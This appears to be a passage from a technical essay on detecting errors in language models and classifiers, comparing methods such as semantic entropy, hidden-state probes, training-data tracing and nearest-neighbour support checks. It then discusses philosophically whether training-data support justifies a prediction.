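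Repeated samples also cannot reveal an error that the model repeats. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a wrong answer, ten samples will all give that answer about 90% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change with the random seed. They exclude misconceptions learned from the training text.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. On four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low figures are almost a direct result of the definition, which selects errors with no variation in meaning. Other methods also did worse on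 self-consistent errors, which is more informative. For a classifier trained on the model's hidden states and tested on a different dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.86–0.92 to 0.69–0.79.

The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. One model had values of 0.45 and 0.91 on trivia questions, so an even mix of errors would give an overall AUROC of 0.68. Tan and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion weights and found that larger ones made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so semantic entropy should become less effective as models grow. Farquhar and colleagues saw no such decline between 7 and 70 billion weights, but they tested older models.

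A second model can reveal some of these repeated errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added a classifier trained on a second model's hidden states, the AUROC for self-consistent errors rose to between 0.79 and 0.88 in the tests across datasets. This supports the reasoning behind ensembles, but the second model was always larger than the first and, in three of the four cases, came from another developer. Copies of one design trained on the same text may share more errors.

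### Cheaper signals from a single pass

Sampling many answers and comparing their meanings takes time. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, instead estimate whether a model can answer a question before it generates anything. They prompt the model to say "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer accurately. They compute the probability of "Yes" at each layer and at the last few tokens of the prompt, then take a weighted average centred on the last layer and token. Among the layers, the last gets about 72% of the weight and the second-to-last about 27%.

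On school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-14B, this score had an AUROC of 0.668 and took 0.3 seconds per question, while semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.600 and took 152 seconds. Chen and colleagues describe their score as the best in this comparison, but the probability of the generated answer has a higher AUROC in their table, 0.685. It took 25 seconds, so the advantage of their score is speed. Averaged over three datasets, the score's AUROC was 0.60 for a model with 3.8 billion weights, 0.64 for one with 8 billion and 0.67 for Qwen2.5-14B, so many unanswerable questions would still get through. The score is a form of self-assessment and doesn't measure disagreement between models or support from training text.

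*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table shows the range of AUROC values across the four open models (3 to 14 billion weights) in the main tests.

| Score | Evidence | Question answering | Mathematics | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating | 0.62–0.68 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.67–0.76 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.54–0.64 |
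| Semantic entropy | Meanings of five sampled answers | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.52–0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Whether the samples support or contradict the answer | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.59–0.70 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states, with a classifier trained on labelled answers | 0.74–0.81 | 0.75–0.83 | 0.57–0.67 |

Semantic entropy did much worse on this benchmark than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. The benchmark used newer models, half as many samples and different tasks, and the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. SelfCheckGPT used the same samples and did better, so sampling alone doesn't explain the poor result.

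SAPLMA did best on questions, but it had the advantage of training on answers to other questions in the same dataset, already marked right or wrong. The other four methods needed no such labels. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a similar classifier reached only 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

### Density in the hidden states

None of the 16 detectors measures closeness to the model's training text, so the benchmark doesn't compare disagreement with support. The distance scores developed for image classifiers do have a counterpart for text. In 2022, Ren and colleagues applied one to models for summarisation and translation, which are small by today's standards. They fitted one normal distribution to the hidden representations of the task's training texts and another to those of general text. The score is the difference between two Mahalanobis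 distances:

score = distance from the task's texts − distance from general text

Suppose an oddly formatted news article is 40 units from the news articles in the training set and 55 from general text, while a chess record is 40 units from the training articles and 10 from general text. The first distance alone can't be used to tell them apart. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives a score of −15 for the article and 30 for the chess record, so only the chess record looks foreign to the task.

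Such a score can detect an unfamiliar subject or style, but familiarity is weak evidence of truth. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" are both ordinary sentences on a common subject, but only the second is true. It is also hard to say what lies outside a general-purpose model's training text, which covers almost every subject. Schmaltz's Similarity-Distance-Magnitude method avoids this difficulty by using a separate, labelled set of examples for one classification task.

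In this literature, "density" does not always refer to the density of training data. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a network to predict, from the prompt alone, how the meanings of sampled answers would be distributed, so its density is over answers. The network needs a single pass instead of the 32 samples used in one of the paper's comparisons, but like sampling, it cannot detect an error that the model repeats across its answers.

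### Passages that resemble, state or influence an answer

For a classifier, a nearby training example with the predicted label supports the prediction. When a language model answers a question, for example by saying that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a passage in its training text may resemble the answer, state it, or have influenced the model to produce it.

| Passage in the training text | Contains the answer's wording? | States the answer? |
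|---|---|---|
| "Many visitors wrongly believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney." | Yes | No |
| "Australia's government has its seat in Sydney." | No | Yes |
| "Sydney is Australia's best-known city." | No | No |

Any of these passages could have influenced the model, even the third, which links the two names without mentioning a capital, but nobody can determine their influence by reading them. A passage can also state a wrong answer, as the second does.

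OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in the training text and shows the documents that contain them. It uses an index that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so about 40 comparisons are enough for a trillion positions. The institute built the tool for its OLMo models, whose training text is public. The developers warn that a matching document is not necessarily evidence for the output or a cause of it. In the example, an exact search would find the first passage, which contradicts the answer, and miss the second.

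Training-data attribution estimates influence, usually defined as how much an output would change if a passage had been missing from training. Retraining a large model without each passage is impossible in practice, so influence functions approximate the change:

change in output ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Here g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the passage, and H is the Hessian of the total loss. In a model that predicts the average of n numbers, removing a number that is r above the average lowers the prediction by r/(n − 1), and the formula gives r/n. For n = 100, the error is 1%. The approximation is much rougher in a large language model, because H has to be approximated and training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Repetition is another problem, because if a thousand passages contain the same claim, removing any one of them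 may change almost nothing, even if the answer depends on them together.

Chang and colleagues showed in 2024 that the training passages that state a fact can differ from those that influence a model's answer about it. They applied a gradient-based method to a model with 8 billion weights and a training text of 160 billion tokens. Their method was best at finding passages that influenced the model's answers, but keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. The two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text. Someone checking whether an answer is true should therefore look for passages that state or contradict it, while someone trying to correct the model's behaviour needs the passages that influenced it.

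## Does support from the training data make a prediction justified?

The verdict IK stands for "I know", a stronger claim than "probably right". On the classical account of knowledge, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Virani and colleagues adapt this account by treating the network's output as the belief and nearby training examples as the justification.

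They drop the truth condition because a classifier in use has no access to the true label. They also argue that most scientific knowledge consists of beliefs backed by experiments or proofs, with no separate test of truth. Their "I know" verdict therefore means "I have a justified belief", and that belief can be false, whereas the classical account would not count a wrong prediction as knowledge. This makes the value of the verdict depend entirely on the justification.

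### Right, supported and still lucky

Gettier argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In his example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins too. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because his evidence was about Jones.

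A classifier can be right by similar luck. Suppose every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, and the network represents each photograph by two features. The background feature is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, while the animal feature is only 0.1 for a cow and −0.1 for a camel. A new photograph of a cow on grass is correctly classified and gets IK, but the training cows are close to it mainly because they also show grass. With a radius of 0.5, a camel on grass also gets IK as a cow, because it is 0.2 from the nearest cow and 2 from the nearest camel.

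An ensemble can make the same mistake. Let its members be linear models of these two features, with targets of 1 for cows and −1 for camels and a standard deviation of 1 for the initial weights. The results for the camel on grass depend on the size of the animal feature:

| Size of the animal feature | Ensemble outputs | Verdict with a radius of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Mean 0.98, standard deviation 0.20 | IK as a cow |
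| 1 | Mean 0, standard deviation 1.41 | IDK |

In the first row, nearly every ensemble member predicts a cow. In the second, half of them predict a camel, and no training example lies within the radius. Both methods give a warning if the animal has enough weight in the representation, and both fail if the background dominates. Searching for nearby training examples by comparing pixels may not help either, because the background usually fills most of the picture.

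Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a medical example based on work by DeGrave and colleagues. A network learns to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, but the images of infected and uninfected patients come from different collections, so the network picks up differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. Vandenburgh compares this with reading the correct time from a stopped clock, but argues that reading clocks is a good method that succeeds here by luck, whereas the network's method itself depends on luck.

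Vandenburgh's remedy is to require that the belief be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. For the cow on grass, this depends on which other animals might have stood there. The prediction may be safe on a dairy farm but unsafe in a zoo, even though the network, the neighbours and the ensemble are the same in both places.

### Evidence or a reliable process

On an evidential view, a belief is justified if it fits the evidence a person has. If a scan resembles 50 training scans that all showed a tumour, those supporting examples are reasons to believe the prediction that this one does too. Virani and colleagues write in these terms and reject cross-validation accuracy as a justification because it describes a whole set of predictions rather than a single one. But as Vandenburgh points out, the output of an accurate network is itself evidence for what it predicts. So on the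 evidential view, supporting examples can add to the evidence for a prediction, but they aren't necessary to justify it.

Reliabilism, by contrast, is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people who rely on machine learning implicitly take this view. In their example, a novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly identify a bird. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert can't fully explain how the recognition works. By the same reasoning, a network's predictions can be justified even if no one understands how it works.

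A reliabilist judges a method by how often the predictions it accepts are right under the relevant conditions, so a well-tested ensemble has as good a claim to justification as a support check. On clean data, support checks had no clear advantage over a softmax threshold, so a reliabilist has no reason to prefer them there. The fixed-radius check did far better on attacked digits, which is a reason to prefer it if such attacks are likely.

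A reliabilist must also decide which process to judge a prediction by, because every prediction belongs to many processes with different success rates. Philosophers call this the generality problem. For example, the digit network was right more often on clean images with an IK verdict than on clean images as a whole. The problem weakens the objection to cross-validation accuracy, because the reason to trust an IK verdict on a single input is the measured accuracy of IK verdicts on many other inputs.

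Reliability also has limits, because a network that does well in tests on one population can fail on another. Smart and colleagues mention a similar failure in dragonflies, which find water by the way it polarises light. Oil polarises light more strongly, so dragonflies often land in pools of oil and get stuck.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record alone can't justify believing that a network is reliable. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on test data but behave differently in use. Extreme cases can also be more common than people expect. A value more than 5 units from the centre has a probability of less than one in a million under a standard normal distribution, but about 13% under a standard Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. Nobody can work out what a network has learned by inspecting it,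 so it is hard to tell in advance which networks will fail.

Duede's argument gives a reason to use both families of methods. An ensemble compares networks that did equally well in testing, and an empty support can reveal a rare case that the training set doesn't cover. Neither removes the problem completely. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) lists a change in the distribution and reliance on confounding information as two reasons why well-tested models fail in use. The camel on grass involves both, and with the small animal feature it passes both the ensemble check and the support check.

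In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán agrees that justification doesn't require access to a model's inner workings, but denies that accuracy is enough. Computational reliabilism bases justification on several indicators of reliability, including the algorithm's technical robustness, its place in scientific practice and the debate through which communities come to accept it.

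Durán's test case is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to distinguish ID photographs of 730 people convicted of or wanted for crimes from those of about 1,120 other people. Its AUROC was 0.954, which Durán misreads as the share of faces classified correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result was not simply overfitting. Durán still holds that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of facial features, however accurate the network is.

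A support check would probably not have exposed the problem, since a network that separates the two groups so well is likely to place many photographs among others with the same label. A strict reliabilist might object that if the network were accurate on new people, its outputs would be justified. Durán can point to the other indicators in reply, but their weight depends on the context and none of them guarantees reliability. Computational reliabilism therefore doesn't settle whether an ensemble or a support check better justifies a prediction.

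### Are the neighbours the network's reasons?

The network doesn't use the neighbour search to produce its answer. Suppose a classifier puts its boundary midway between the closest examples of two classes. Class B has examples at −1 and below, and class A has one example at 1 and 50 near 10, so the boundary is at 0. An input at 10 gets the label A, and its 50 nearest neighbours all have that label. Deleting all 50 and retraining the classifier would change neither the boundary nor the prediction, because the boundary depends only on the examples at −1 and 1, which are not among the neighbours. Neighbours can thus be evidence for a prediction without having influenced it. Finding the examples that did influence it requires training-data attribution. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors takes its answer from the neighbours' labels, so in that method the neighbours do influence the prediction.

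Training labels may be wrong, and a support can still be pure if the errors are systematic, although scattered errors tend to make it mixed. If mechanics always file one kind of hydraulic leak under landing gear, the network learns the mistake, and the neighbouring training examples have the same wrong label. The members of an ensemble would learn the mistake too. Smart and colleagues describe foundationalism, the view that justification ends in basic beliefs that need no further support. Training labels serve as the basic beliefs in an epistemic classifier, although each label is only somebody's earlier judgement.

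The problem could grow if a company added records the network had tagged to the training set, because later predictions would then get part of their support from the network's own earlier outputs. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a related loop in AI agents, in which repeated success strengthens an agent's commitment to a wrong causal model until the environment changes.

Measuring similarity is also a problem, because the distances come from the network being examined. Durán calls it circular to justify an output by the functions that produced it. Durán is criticising transparency methods, but the objection also applies to the camel on grass, where the features that cause the error also select the neighbours that appear to confirm the prediction. The check isn't entirely circular, because the labels come from people and can contradict the network's prediction, as they did for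 some of the attacked time series. Measuring similarity with a second network would make the check more independent, but not if that network was also trained on photographs in which cows always stand on grass.

### Corroboration after the fact

A defender of support can reply that a belief may be justified whatever caused it. For example, someone who guesses a telephone number and then finds it in the directory has good reason to accept it, because checking the directory would have revealed a wrong guess.

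In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly distinguish transparency, or openness about an algorithm's inner workings, from justifiability, or its ability to provide understanding of why a decision is correct. They argue that justifiability better serves goals such as trust and the ability to contest a decision. A list of neighbours provides at most part of this understanding, because it doesn't show which shared feature makes the label correct.

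Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, accept that a model's prediction can be evidence if the model has predicted accurately in the past, even if nobody knows how it works. They argue that showing how the world works requires outside premises, such as independent theory or experiments on the phenomenon itself, in addition to a reliable model and an accurate description of it. Pure support may therefore help to justify a tumour diagnosis without showing what distinguishes tumours from healthy tissue.

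Corroboration is stronger evidence when fewer wrong predictions pass the same check. Suppose 90% of a network's predictions are right, and 95% of the right ones get IK. If 20% of the wrong ones also get IK, the verdict raises the probability that a prediction is right from 90% to 97.7%. If a shared background causes the errors and 95% of them get IK, the probability stays at 90%. These rates have to be measured in tests, so even someone who treats neighbours as evidence needs the same measurements as a reliabilist.

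The neighbouring training examples are also evidence about cases other than the one being predicted. Vandenburgh discusses a court case about a crash in which the only evidence against a bus company is that it runs 80% of the city's buses. The company probably caused the crash, but the statistic has no direct connection to that crash and isn't enough to hold the company liable.

Pure support can be just as uninformative. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease, the network calls everyone healthy, and its features contain no information about the disease. A patient's three nearest neighbours are all healthy with probability 0.98³, so about 94% of patients get IK. About 98% of those predictions are right, but the check provides no information about any particular patient. An ensemble of such networks would also agree on every patient. Comparing the accuracy of IK verdicts with the 98% achieved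 by always answering "healthy" reveals the problem, and neighbours chosen by informative features would provide a better check. Smart and colleagues add that in high-stakes uses, even a reliable process doesn't provide moral justification, which requires robust human procedures around the model's outputs.

### The Justification Deficit

*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces the Justification Deficit, a measure of how far a model's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. The measure is a diagnostic, not a training method. In experiments on two benchmarks with known causal structure, high accuracy did not guarantee a low deficit.

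A simple calculation illustrates the idea, though it is not the paper's measure. Let a network's logit gap in favour of "cow" be s + 4b, where s is 1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and b is 1 for grass and −1 for sand:

| Photograph | Logit gap | Confidence in "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 5 | 0.993 |
| Camel on grass | 3 | 0.953 |
| Cow on sand | −3 | 0.047 |

Replacing the cow with a camel barely changes the network's confidence, while replacing the grass with sand almost eliminates it. Unlike support and disagreement, this test compares a single network's outputs before and after a change that shouldn't matter. The Justification Deficit also describes a model's confident predictions as a group, so it doesn't replace a judgment about a single input.

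A network's ordinary predictions may not show which feature it relies on. If cows always stand on grass and camels on sand, a network that uses the animal and one that uses the background can give identical answers. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports a proof that no monitor built from a model's predictions alone can detect this class of failure better than chance, and that detection requires examining the model's structure. An ensemble provides predictions from several models, which may disagree about a camel on grass, but their agreement doesn't show that they rely on the animal. Support is calculated from the hidden layers, but it uses only distances and labels, which don't reveal which feature made the examples close to each other.

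It is difficult to decide which features the Justification Deficit should treat as irrelevant. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. One causal definition covers any feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal and therefore unreliable once the data-generating process changes. But a forecaster is justified in relying on a working barometer, even though barometers don't cause storms. A measure that penalised every non-causal feature would count such forecasts as suspect.

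Outside benchmarks with known causal structure, people have to supply this knowledge. If they know that the background is irrelevant, they can also add photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass to the training set. A camel on grass would then have neighbours of both classes in the original two-feature representation, and the verdict on classifying it as a cow would change from IK to IMK.
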